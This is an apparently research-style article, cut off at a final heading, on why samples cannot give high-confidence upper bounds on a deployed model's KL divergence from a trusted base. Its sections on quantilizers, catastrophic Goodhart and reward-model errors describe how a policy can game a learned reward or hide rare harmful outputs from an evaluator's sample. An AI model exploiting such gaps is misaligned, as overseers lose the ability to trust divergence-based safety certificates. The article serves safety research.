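# High-confidence upper bounds on divergence from samples when log density ratios are heavy-tailed

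## What a bound on divergence from a trusted base model guarantees

Many proposals for safe AI start from a source of outputs that people already have reason to trust, such as human behaviour or an earlier model with a good record, and limit how far a new system can depart from it. A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the new system's divergence from the trusted source is small, outcomes that were rare under the trusted source stay fairly rare under the new system. Developers usually estimate the divergence by averaging over samples, but the average can be small when the true divergence is large, because outputs too rare to appear in the sample can account for most of it. A high-confidence upper bound is computed from the same samples and is at least as large as the true divergence with a stated probability, such as 95%.

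### The quantities

The deployed distribution P is the distribution of outputs of the system under examination. The base distribution Q is that of the trusted reference. An output x means everything the system emits in one run, so a whole answer or a whole episode and not a single word. Each x has a density under both, p(x) and q(x), and for text the density is simply the probability. The log density ratio is L = ln(p(x)/q(x)) for an x drawn from P. Its unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms: one nat is a factor of e ≈ 2.718. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average of L under P:

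KL(P||Q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)).

For continuous outputs an integral replaces the sum, and the value is infinite if P gives positive probability to something that Q rules out. Take a chatbot with only three possible replies to some request:

| Reply | q | p | p/q | L | p · L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.29 | 0.230 |
| Refusal | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.96 | −0.143 |
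| Harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 1.61 | 0.080 |

The last column sums to KL(P||Q) = 0.167 nats. The average of L under P is never negative, although a single L can be, as it is for the refusal. KL(P||Q) is minus the average of ln(q/p) under P, and because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, that average is at most Σ p·(q/p − 1), which is at most 0. Swapping P and Q changes the value, and KL(Q||P) is 0.184 here.

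### Why compare a system with a base

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a 2016 design for software agents, ranks the actions in a base distribution by how well they serve the agent's goal and picks at random from the top fraction. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the design, states that an agent that picks from the top 10% (a 0.1-quantilizer) has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution.

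Reinforcement learning from human feedback tunes a chat model to score well on a reward function fitted to human ratings, and the fit always has some error. Developers therefore often maximise E[U] − β·KL(P||Q), where U is the learned reward, P is the tuned model, Q is the model before tuning and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from Q. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty as a way to limit the consequences of reward errors and proves that it can fail. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are too frequent, some policies with almost no KL reach arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the base model.

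In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask for more than a penalty. Their framework combines a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier that certifies the system against both. The certificate may be a "reliable and sound upper bound" on the probability of violating the specification. They argue that tests alone fall short of this because testers can miss failures. ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation, and users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

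### From a divergence to a probability of harm

Call A the set of outputs that violate the specification. A bound on KL becomes a bound on P(A) through the data processing inequality, which holds that no processing of the outputs can make two distributions easier to tell apart. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* include the case needed here, where the processing reduces each output to one bit, harmful or not. Write kl(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) for the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. Then

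kl(P(A), Q(A)) ≤ KL(P||Q).

To prove it, split the densities. For x in A, p(x) = P(A)·p(x|A), where p(x|A) is the density of x among harmful outputs only, and q(x) splits in the same way. So on A the log ratio L equals ln(P(A)/Q(A)) plus ln(p(x|A)/q(x|A)), and a matching formula holds on the harmless outputs, the set B. Averaging under P gives an exact identity:

KL(P||Q) = kl(P(A), Q(A)) + P(A)·KL_A + P(B)·KL_B.

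Here KL_A is the divergence between the two systems' output distributions conditional on the output being harmful, and KL_B is the same conditional on it being harmless. Neither can be negative, so dropping the terms that contain them gives the inequality. For the chatbot above, kl(0.05, 0.01) is 0.041 nats, well below the full divergence of 0.167 nats.

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, take the remaining step to an explicit formula. With a = P(A) and b = Q(A), expand:

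kl(a, b) = a·ln(1/b) + (1 − a)·ln(1/(1 − b)) + [a·ln a + (1 − a)·ln(1 − a)].

The middle term is never negative. The bracket is lowest at a = 1/2, where it equals −ln 2. Hence kl(a, b) ≥ a·ln(1/b) − ln 2, and so

P(A) ≤ (KL(P||Q) + ln 2) / ln(1/Q(A)).

Suppose the base model produces a harmful output with probability Q(A) = 10⁻⁹, and the deployed system has a KL divergence of 1 nat from the base. The formula then bounds the deployed system's probability of harm by (1 + ln 2)/ln(10⁹) = 1.693/20.72, or about 8.2%. Solving kl(a, 10⁻⁹) = 1 numerically for a gives the exact limit, about 5.9%.

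No argument from KL alone can improve on the 5.9%, because a system P can reach it by drawing from the base's harmful outputs with probability 0.059 and from its harmless outputs otherwise. Both leftover terms in the identity then vanish. L is about 17.9 nats on every harmful output, so together these outputs contribute 0.059 × 17.9 ≈ 1.06 to the average, and the harmless outputs bring it down to 1. A divergence of one nat is thus compatible with a 59-million-fold increase in the rate of harm. A much safer base lowers the limit only slightly. At Q(A) = 10⁻¹⁸ the formula still allows about 4%, because the denominator grows only with the logarithm of 1/Q(A). Protection is complete only when Q(A) = 0, since an outcome that is impossible under the base stays impossible under any policy with finite KL from it, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't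 do*.

### What a cap on the ratio guarantees

A ratio cap M is a number with p(x)/q(x) ≤ M for every output x. Summing p(x) ≤ M·q(x) over the harmful outputs gives

P(A) ≤ M·Q(A).

If the density ratio never exceeds M, then KL ≤ ln M, because the average log ratio cannot exceed the largest. A bound on KL does not cap the ratio, so it gives a weaker bound on harm. This table compares the two conditions, again with Q(A) = 10⁻⁹. The last column gives the harm bound for a system whose ratio never exceeds e raised to the given KL.

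| KL in nats | Simple formula | Exact limit from KL | With ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.68% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 8.2% | 5.9% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 49% |

A quantilizer's guarantee comes from a cap on the ratio between how often it picks an action and how often the base does. Carey (2019) proves in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that restricting a quantilizer to the top fraction f of the base caps this ratio at M = 1/f, so the 0.1-quantilizer has M = 10. The caps multiply over a sequence of choices, so nine choices allow a ratio of 10⁹, which leaves no protection against a one-in-a-billion harm. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

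Best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward, has both a small KL and a capped density ratio. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) shows that P(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − Q(A))^N for any reward, because a harmful output can be returned only if at least one of the N draws is harmful. For N = 10 and Q(A) = 10⁻⁹, this bound is about 10⁻⁸. The KL of best-of-10 is at most ln 10 − 0.9 = 1.40 nats, which by itself guarantees only that P(A) is at most 8.1%. Pinsker's inequality, P(A) ≤ Q(A) + √(KL/2), gives a bound of 84%.

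Caps on the likelihood ratio have recently been used to control deployed systems. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe policy to find how high they can set the cap for a more capable, untested policy while keeping expected harm within a user-set tolerance. A bound on the hockey-stick divergence is intermediate between a cap on every output and a bound on the average over all outputs. It limits how much probability P can place beyond a given ratio.

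### The base has to be the trusted thing

Both conversions take Q(A) as given and give guarantees relative to Q, which may itself only imitate what people trust. Cohen and colleagues use an example with two coins to show that a policy can be close to a model, and the model close to a trusted person, while the policy is far from the person. Suppose the person never takes some action, the model takes it with probability 0.005, and the deployed policy equals the model. Then KL(person||model) is 0.005 nats and KL(policy||model) is zero, but KL(policy||person) is infinite. Training on human data typically makes only KL(person||model) small, so the model can still take actions the person would never take.

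Cohen and colleagues also tested what an agent can do under a KL limit. An agent built on the language model Mixtral played a teacher in a chat, a second copy of the base model played the student, and the reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. The agent's KL from the base model was held to 10 or 20 nats over the whole episode. With 20 nats the agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL accrued in the first few turns, and staying silent added little after that. Ten nats correspond to a factor of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. So the 10-nat agent was probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data. They recommend that developers consider total KL rather than KL per token,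 because the total determines the odds of a harmful episode. At 0.01 nats per token, 1,000 tokens add up to 10 nats.

### Errors in one direction are the dangerous ones

Suppose the true KL is 1 nat and Q(A) = 10⁻⁹. If an evaluator reports 0.1 nats, the certified harm rate is below 0.68%, when the real rate could be as high as 5.9%. If the evaluator reports 10 nats, the certificate is true but nearly worthless, and the developer holds back a usable system or pulls it closer to the base than necessary. Kulynych and Asoodeh note the same asymmetry in one of their algorithms, where an overestimate at the optimisation step still yields a valid bound but an underestimate can invalidate it.

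A high-confidence upper bound is built for this asymmetry. It is a rule that turns n samples into a number U such that

Pr[U ≥ KL(P||Q)] ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is over the random draw of the samples. The failure probability α is the share of repeated evaluations in which U would land below the truth, so α = 0.05 allows one false bound in twenty. It is a different quantity from P(A), the rate at which the deployed system does harm. Because the limit on P(A) rises with KL, an evaluator can put U in place of KL and keep the same confidence. A rule that works for every possible P, with no assumption about its tails, is distribution-free.

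A point estimate, such as the sample average of L, has no such guarantee, because even a well-behaved average falls below the truth about half the time. Evaluators calculate the standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary from one sample to the next, from only the values they observed. Both can be misleading, as in a case from Kwa and colleagues. Searching for text that a reward model would overrate, they found a string to which the chat model Llama 2-chat gives a log probability of about −1,340. A system that copies Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and emits this string the other 1% has a KL of about 13.3 nats from it. An evaluator who draws 100 outputs has a 37% chance of never seeing the string. If the string doesn't appear, every observed L is ln 0.99 ≈ −0.01, so the average is −0.01, the standard error is zero, and adding any number of standard errors leaves the estimate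 13 nats too low.

### What the evaluator can compute

Which methods an evaluator can use depends on their access to the two systems. With two ordinary language models, the evaluator can compute both densities at any sampled output, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Every sample from P then gives an exact value of L.

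Often we can compute ln q(x) for each sample x but not ln p(x). The deployed system may be a pipeline that drafts several answers, calls tools and discards what a filter rejects. It is easy to sample from, but the probability that it produces a particular text is a sum over every path through the pipeline that could have led to that text.

In the remaining case, the evaluator has only samples. Carey's quantilizers worked from recordings of people playing, including 380 games of Video Pinball, and nobody can write down the probability that a person plays a given game. The evaluator must therefore estimate the ratio from two collections of outputs. Kulynych and Asoodeh can sort the observed ratios when the densities are known, but with samples alone they must search a family of functions for the one that best separates P from Q. Their error guarantees for both algorithms assume that the ratio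 has a finite cap.

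## Why log density ratios have one light tail and one uncontrolled tail

An evaluator who can compute both densities knows L exactly for every sample from P, but must still estimate the average of L under P from those samples. L is very negative for outputs that the deployed system produces far less often than the base does, and very positive for outputs that it produces far more often. A short proof limits how common very negative values can be under P, for every pair of distributions. Very positive values have no such limit, and they can make the true KL larger than the estimate.

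### The lower tail

Write W = q(x)/p(x) for an x drawn from P, so that W = e^(−L). The average of W under P is the sum of p(x)·q(x)/p(x), which is the sum of q(x) over the outputs that P can produce. Since q sums to 1 over all outputs,

E_P[W] ≤ 1.

Markov's inequality turns this average into a statement about extremes. W is never negative, so for any k > 0 it is at least k whenever W ≥ k and at least 0 otherwise. Averaging gives E_P[W] ≥ k·P(W ≥ k), hence P(W ≥ k) ≤ 1/k. Now set k = e^t. W reaches e^t exactly when L falls to −t or below, so

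P(L ≤ −t) ≤ e^(−t).

Whatever P and Q are, a sample has L ≤ −10 with probability at most 1 in 22,000. The same argument underlies a family of statistical tests. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. W is an e-value for the hypothesis that the data come from P. *Universal Inference Meets Random Projections* (2021) uses this argument, with the true density in the denominator, to prove its test valid, and credits the result to Wasserman and colleagues.

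The negative values also have little effect on the average. Because ln w ≤ w/e for every positive w, they can lower it by at most 1/e ≈ 0.37 nats. (The refusals of the three-reply chatbot lowered it by 0.14.)

Exchanging P and Q in the proof gives Q(L ≥ t) ≤ e^(−t). Outputs that the deployed system produces at least e²⁰ times as often as the base does are therefore very rare under the base. This does not bound how often P produces them, which is what an evaluator needs to know.

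### The upper tail

L can have any upper tail, however heavy. Let P be the distribution of any random variable X ≥ 0, and let the base density be q(x) = p(x)·e^(−x). Then ln(p(x)/q(x)) = x, so L has the same distribution as X. Because e^(−x) ≤ 1, q has total probability at most 1, and Q can put the rest on a point that P never produces.

To see why an upper bound on KL needs that tail, choose a threshold c and split the average there:

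KL(P||Q) = E_P[min(L, c)] + ∫ P(L > t) dt, with the integral running from c to infinity.

Samples can accurately estimate the first term, since min(L, c) never exceeds c and has a light lower tail. The integral is the area under the upper tail beyond c. If no sample exceeds c, the evaluator learns that P(L > c) is small, but the area can still be large. For example, outputs with probability 0.001 and L = 10,000 add 10 nats to the KL. A lower bound on KL can omit the integral because it is never negative. An upper bound on KL requires an upper bound on the integral, and the next section proves that samples alone cannot provide one.

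### Three pairs of distributions

Two Gaussians with the same variance are the benign case. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, works it out for differential privacy, a field that asks how much an algorithm's output reveals about one person's data and calls L the privacy loss. Let P have mean μ, Q have mean μ′ and both have variance σ². The squared terms in the two exponents cancel, which leaves

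L = (μ − μ′)(2x − μ − μ′) / (2σ²).

L is linear in x, so it is also Gaussian. Its mean is the KL divergence, ρ = (μ − μ′)²/(2σ²), and its variance is 2ρ. If μ and μ′ are 1.14 standard deviations apart, the KL divergence is 0.65 nats and the standard deviation of L is 1.14. The largest of 10,000 samples of L is typically near 5 nats.

Now keep a standard Gaussian as the base and let P be a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This is a bell-shaped curve whose tails fall as a power of x, with density 0.368·(1 + x²/3)^(−2). Then

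L = x²/2 − 2·ln(1 + x²/3) − 0.08.

The KL is again 0.65 nats, and L never falls below −0.16. The upper tail is another matter. For large x the density of P is about 3.31/x⁴, so P(|x| > s) is about 2.21/s³. L exceeds t when |x| exceeds roughly √(2t), and substituting gives

P(L > t) ≈ 0.78·t^(−1.5).

The average of L² is the integral of 2t·P(L > t), plus a small contribution from negative values of L. The integrand shrinks only as t^(−0.5), so the integral diverges and L has infinite variance. One sample in 10,000 exceeds 381 nats, and the largest of 10,000 samples has a median of about 490 nats. Outputs above 381 nats contribute 0.12 of the KL's 0.65 nats, but an evaluator with 10,000 samples has a 37% chance of seeing none of them. The error of the average shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many samples, compared with four times if the variance were finite. Underestimating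 the KL is the more dangerous error, and with this tail the average of a large sample falls below the true KL two times in three.

In the third pair, the deployed system sometimes produces an output that the base cannot. Suppose a chatbot gives some reply once in 1,000 runs and the base never gives it. L is infinite on that reply, and so is the KL. An evaluator who draws 100 samples has a 90% chance of missing that reply, in which case every observed L is ordinary.

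### Large, unbounded, heavy-tailed and infinite

L can be large without being heavy-tailed. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) shows that for two Laplace distributions (two-sided exponentials) of equal scale, L is a difference of two absolute values. It therefore never exceeds the distance between the centres divided by the scale. With centres 20 scale units apart, the KL is 19 nats, but no sample has L above 20. The table includes this pair alongside the others, and adds a Student t with 2 degrees of freedom, for which every L is finite but the average L is not.

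| Deployed P and base Q | KL in nats | Standard deviation of L | 99.99th percentile of L | Behaviour of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace pair, 20 units apart | 19 | 1.7 | 20 | Large but bounded |
| Gaussian pair, 1.14σ apart | 0.65 | 1.14 | 4.9 | Unbounded, light-tailed |
| Student t (3) and Gaussian | 0.65 | Infinite | 381 | Heavy-tailed, finite average |
| Student t (2) and Gaussian | Infinite | Undefined | About 4,990 | Heavy-tailed, infinite average |
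| Reply the base never gives, probability 0.001 | Infinite | Undefined | Infinite | Infinite at one output |

L is unbounded if the ratio has no cap, and heavy-tailed if P(L > t) falls more slowly than any exponential. *What's in a ball?* (2015), a study of how to describe uncertainty about a model, reserves "fat-tailed" for tails that follow a power law, as those of L do in both Student t examples. An evaluator can't tell from a sample which row applies. The two Student t distributions look much alike over a few hundred draws, but one has a KL of 0.65 nats and the other's is infinite.

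### Text, where L is a sum over tokens

For a language model the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so L is a sum:

L = Σ ln( p(token | earlier tokens) / q(token | earlier tokens) ).

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators* that nobody can compute the exact KL between two such models over whole sequences, because there are too many sequences to sum over. Developers estimate it from samples instead. In the method from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, they generate text from the tuned model, score each token under both models and sum the differences.

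The range of that sum grows with length. If no token's log ratio exceeds b, L can be as large as b times the number of tokens. The improbable string that Kwa and colleagues found by searching over 133-token contexts has a log probability of −1,340, or roughly 10 nats per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token output that the deployed system emits once in 10,000 runs has L near 10,000 and adds about 1 nat to the KL. An evaluator who draws 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of missing it.

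A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many texts, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a distribution over a finite set is never heavy-tailed in the strict sense. They call a quantity effectively heavy-tailed if it has a wide range and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over that range. That definition suits L here, since a bound of several thousand nats is too loose to be useful. L can also be infinite for text, because some samplers draw only from the 50 most likely next tokens and give every other token probability zero. If the base is such a sampler and the other distribution can produce even one token outside its list, the KL is infinite.

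### How well sampling works on a fine-tuned GPT-2

The sample average of L is the Monte Carlo estimator of KL. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated evaluations equals the true value, but it is noisy and can even come out negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed replacing L with

L + W − 1, where W = q(x)/p(x) as before.

If P can produce everything that Q can, the average of W is exactly 1, so the extra terms average to zero and the estimator stays unbiased. The estimator is also never negative, because ln W ≤ W − 1. In Schulman's tests on Gaussian pairs, the extra terms reduced the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate from 20 times the true value to 1.42 times when the true KL was 0.005, but only from 2 times to 1.7 times when it was 0.5.

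Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared these estimators on real models and added a Rao-Blackwellized one. Rao-Blackwellization is a standard way to reduce variance by replacing a random quantity with its average given something already known. The model computes its whole next-token distribution at each step of a sampled text, so the estimator calculates the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that step, regardless of which token the model drew there. The sum over steps is unbiased and never negative. Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is no greater than that of the Monte Carlo estimator, provided both variances are finite.

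They started with a GPT-2 model already trained on IMDB film reviews and tuned it towards positive reviews with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as preferred. They used the first 2 to 8 tokens of 512 held-out reviews as prompts and drew 4,000 continuations of each prompt from the tuned model. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimates when each uses 1, 5 or 10 samples per prompt.

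| Estimator | 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Schulman's, extra terms weighted to fit the data | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Rao-Blackwellization roughly halved the variance, which has about the same effect as doubling the sample size. Schulman's estimator had 16 times the standard deviation of the plain average. Amini and colleagues trace the noise to negative reviews, which the base model wrote often and the tuned model almost never writes. When the tuned model does write one, W is enormous, and for some prompts its variance can be unbounded. The lower-tail bound P(W ≥ k) ≤ 1/k makes the lower tail of L light, but it still allows W = e^(−L) to have infinite variance. Schulman's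 extra terms therefore add noise from the harmless lower tail of L. They leave the dangerous upper tail unchanged, because W is close to zero there and the estimator is approximately L − 1.

The shortfall from 6.76 to 6.28 means that the sampled values of W averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in computing the ratio. A sample with too few of the rare negative reviews would also lower the average. Training code usually applies Schulman's formula to each token separately, as Shah and colleagues describe, and the ratio for one token is much less extreme than the ratio for a whole text.

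### Lower variance does not bound the tail

The ±0.16 in the first row appears to describe an average over the 512 prompts. If so, a single output's L has a standard deviation of about 0.16 × √512 ≈ 3.6 nats. A Gaussian L with the same mean would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 6.76) ≈ 3.7 nats, so the bulk of L for this tuned GPT-2 looks much like the benign Gaussian case. But this estimate uses only continuations the model produced, and a failure with probability one in a billion would almost certainly not have appeared among them.

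The Rao-Blackwellized estimator also underestimates the KL when the sample misses a rare, improbable string. In the earlier example, the deployed system emits such a string in 1% of runs and otherwise copies Llama 2-chat. Suppose the base gives the string's first token probability e^(−10), in line with the average over its tokens. The estimator uses exact next-token probabilities, so it accounts for the deployed system starting with this token about 1% of the time, even if no sampled text does. This gives a first-step KL of 0.044 nats. But once a text has begun with some other token, the two systems behave identically, so every later step contributes zero. When the string is absent from the sample, nearly every text therefore yields 0.044, which is slightly better than the plain average but still 13 nats below the true KL. The estimator's true standard deviation is over 100 nats, but the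 sample shows almost none of this variation.

*Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer estimator that saves memory by summing over only the most likely next tokens. It reports that the result closely tracks the Rao-Blackwellized estimator with near-zero variance. This is useful for a training penalty, but an upper bound must also account for the omitted tokens. If the deployed model gives an omitted token probability 0.001 and the base model gives it 10⁻¹², that token adds 0.02 nats at a single step. A certificate would need a limit on variance or some other moment that covers unsampled outputs, and that limit has to come from outside the sample.

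### Heavy-tailed reward error is a separate problem

The failure of the KL penalty that Kwa and colleagues proved also depends on a heavy tail, but in the reward rather than the log density ratio. They call it catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true usefulness and X is the error. If U is heavy-tailed under the base, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has average reward above M and KL divergence from the base below ε.

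The proof picks a high reward level t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, scaling the probabilities of all outputs above t by one factor and those of all outputs below it by another. The average reward rises by at least about c, since the reward now exceeds t with probability c/t. The KL is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/Q(U > t)). For any a > 0, a heavy-tailed reward has Q(U > t) > e^(−at) once t is large enough, so the KL drops below a·c.

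Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a base reward that follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a policy that raises the chance of a reward above t to t^(−0.8). At t = 100, the policy's average reward is about 3.8, against zero for the base, and its KL is 0.23 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the average reward is about 24 and the KL is 0.0005 nats. L is bounded here because it takes only two values, 30.3 nats and almost exactly zero. Even an evaluator who knew the KL exactly would not have ruled this policy out.

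The reverse holds for the improbable string, where L is about 1,335 nats but the reward is only 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Emitting the string 1% of the time therefore raises the average reward by about 0.02.

A KL bound still limits the probability of any set of outputs when reward error is heavy-tailed. The policy at t = 1,000,000 gets its extreme rewards in only 16 runs per million. But the bound does not limit the average of a quantity that can be arbitrarily large on those few runs. Kwa and colleagues prove that a cap on KL does cap the average reward if the reward is light-tailed under the base. If V and X are also independent, V is unbounded, and the reward has a continuous distribution, then weakening the penalty makes true usefulness grow without limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

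Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models' scores. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts from Llama 2-chat looked roughly Gaussian, as did a smaller Pythia-based model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. These results suggest that reward error is light-tailed in current open models, though they warn that future reward models may differ. We can't infer the upper tail of L from these results, because it depends on how a particular deployed system differs from its base.

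## Why samples alone cannot give an upper bound on KL divergence

For almost any deployed system P, there is another system P′ that behaves like P on nearly every run but has a far larger KL divergence from the base. An evaluator with n samples usually cannot tell which of the two produced them. An upper bound that is valid for P′ must therefore also be large on samples from P, even if P is identical to the base.

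### A rare addition that the samples miss

Let R be a distribution over outputs that the base almost never produces, let γ be a small weight, and define

P′ = (1 − γ)P + γR.

Each run of P′ amounts to a biased coin flip that selects R with probability γ and P otherwise. The density p′ = (1 − γ)p + γr is at least (1 − γ)p and also at least γr. Split KL(P′||Q) into its two parts and apply the matching inequality to each:

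KL(P′||Q) = (1 − γ)·E_P[ln(p′/q)] + γ·E_R[ln(p′/q)]

≥ (1 − γ)·(KL(P||Q) + ln(1 − γ)) + γ·(KL(R||Q) + ln γ).

Collecting the logarithms gives

KL(P′||Q) ≥ (1 − γ)·KL(P||Q) + γ·KL(R||Q) − h(γ),

where h(γ) = −γ·ln γ − (1 − γ)·ln(1 − γ) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of the coin flip in nats. It never exceeds ln 2, and at γ = 10⁻⁵ it is about 0.0001.

Let R be the base Q conditioned on a set B of outputs that has small probability b. R has density q/b on B, so the log ratio of R to Q is ln(1/b) on every output in B, and KL(R||Q) = ln(1/b). If Q has sets of arbitrarily small positive probability, as every continuous distribution does, then KL(R||Q) can be arbitrarily large.

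All n samples from P′ come from P with probability (1 − γ)ⁿ. The table shows how often 10,000 samples include none from R, and how large KL(R||Q) must be for the R component to contribute 10 nats.

| Weight γ | Chance that 10,000 samples miss R | KL(R\|\|Q) needed to add 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 37% | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 10,000,000 |

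With a standard Gaussian base, a million nats corresponds to outputs about 1,414 standard deviations from the centre. Such a system would be bizarre, but a distribution-free bound must hold for it too.

### The bound has to be infinite

Let U be a distribution-free upper bound with failure probability α. The rule that computes U may use complete knowledge of Q, but it learns about P only from the n samples. Pick any number K, and choose R so that KL(P′||Q) ≥ K. Validity under P′ means that U falls below KL(P′||Q) with probability at most α, so it falls below K with probability at most α too. With probability (1 − γ)ⁿ the samples from P′ are simply samples from P, hence

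(1 − γ)ⁿ · Pr_P[U < K] ≤ Pr_P′[U < K] ≤ α.

For n = 10,000, γ = 10⁻⁵ and α = 0.05, this gives Pr_P[U < K] ≤ 0.05/0.905, or about 5.5%. So even when every sample comes from P, U must be at least K in more than 94% of evaluations, whether K is 10 nats or 10 million.

Since γ was arbitrary, we can let it shrink to zero, choosing a new R each time. This gives Pr_P[U < K] ≤ α for every K. Letting K go to infinity then gives Pr_P[U < ∞] ≤ α, so a distribution-free upper bound on KL is infinite with probability at least 1 − α.

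Knowing in advance that the true KL is finite would not help, because P′ has a finite KL whenever P does. A rule that ignores the samples and reports infinity with probability 1 − α and zero otherwise is valid, and no valid rule, whatever statistic it uses, gives a finite bound more often.

### Bahadur and Savage on the mean

The argument is an old one in statistics. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a version of it for the mean of any real quantity. They place three conditions on the family of distributions under consideration:

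- every member has a finite mean;
- every real number is the mean of some member;
- any mixture of two members is also a member.

Under these conditions, samples cannot distinguish one value of the mean from another. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) restates the corollary that if a confidence set is certain to be bounded from below under even one distribution in the family, its worst-case probability of containing the mean is zero. Flipping the sign of the data gives the same result for sets bounded from above.

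The possible distributions of L are exactly those with E_P[e^(−L)] ≤ 1. The previous section proved this inequality for every pair, and its construction q(x) = p(x)·e^(−x) attains every distribution that satisfies it. Any mixture of two such distributions also satisfies the inequality, and leaving out pairs with infinite KL makes every mean finite, so L meets the conditions on mixtures and finite means. But it fails the condition on the range of means, because KL is never negative and the means of L therefore run from zero upwards.

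Half of the theorem still holds for L. The lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* prove the theorem by taking a distribution with mean m and mixing in a second distribution with weight 1/j, so that the mixture has mean m′. The second distribution must then have mean m + j(m′ − m). If m′ is above m, this mean is positive, and some distribution of L has it. If m′ is below m, it is negative for large j, and no distribution of L has a negative mean. A rare addition can therefore raise the mean of L unnoticed but cannot lower it much, so samples of L can give a lower bound on KL but not an upper bound.

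Weaker kinds of evidence fail for the same reason. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) restates the argument for e-values. If the hypothesis is that KL is at least 1 nat and the true KL is 0.1, the adversary can make the hypothesis true by adding one value of L at about 90,000 nats with weight 10⁻⁵, which raises the average to 1. Letting the weight shrink, while the value grows to keep the average at 1, shows that any valid e-value averages at most 1 under the original P. An evaluator who bets against a large KL, at odds that are fair if the KL is large, therefore cannot expect to profit even when the KL is small.

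Assuming that L has a light tail, without specifying how light, does not make an upper bound possible either. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, point out that the impossibility holds even if every distribution in the family has finite moments of all orders. An evaluator needs a numerical limit on the tail. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, build intervals for heavy-tailed data from a known limit on the variance or a lower moment, and note that mean estimation is provably impossible without one.

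Standard methods still return finite intervals, but with no guarantee that they contain the true value. The bootstrap, for example, estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed sample. Romano and Wolf consider a variable that is 1 with a tiny probability and 0 otherwise. If the sample is all zeros, so is every resample, and the bootstrap interval is the single point zero, which misses the true mean. Because this variable is bounded between 0 and 1, valid bounds on its mean exist, so the bootstrap can fail even where other methods work.

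The law of large numbers still guarantees that the sample average of L converges to the true KL for any fixed P with finite KL, but the number of samples needed depends on P. *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* shows that the t-test has the same problem. For every sample size, there is a distribution with mean zero for which the test, run at a nominal 5% error rate, falsely indicates a positive mean 90% of the time. At n = 10,000, that distribution has a single negative value that occurs with probability about 10⁻⁵.

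### Computing both densities does not help enough

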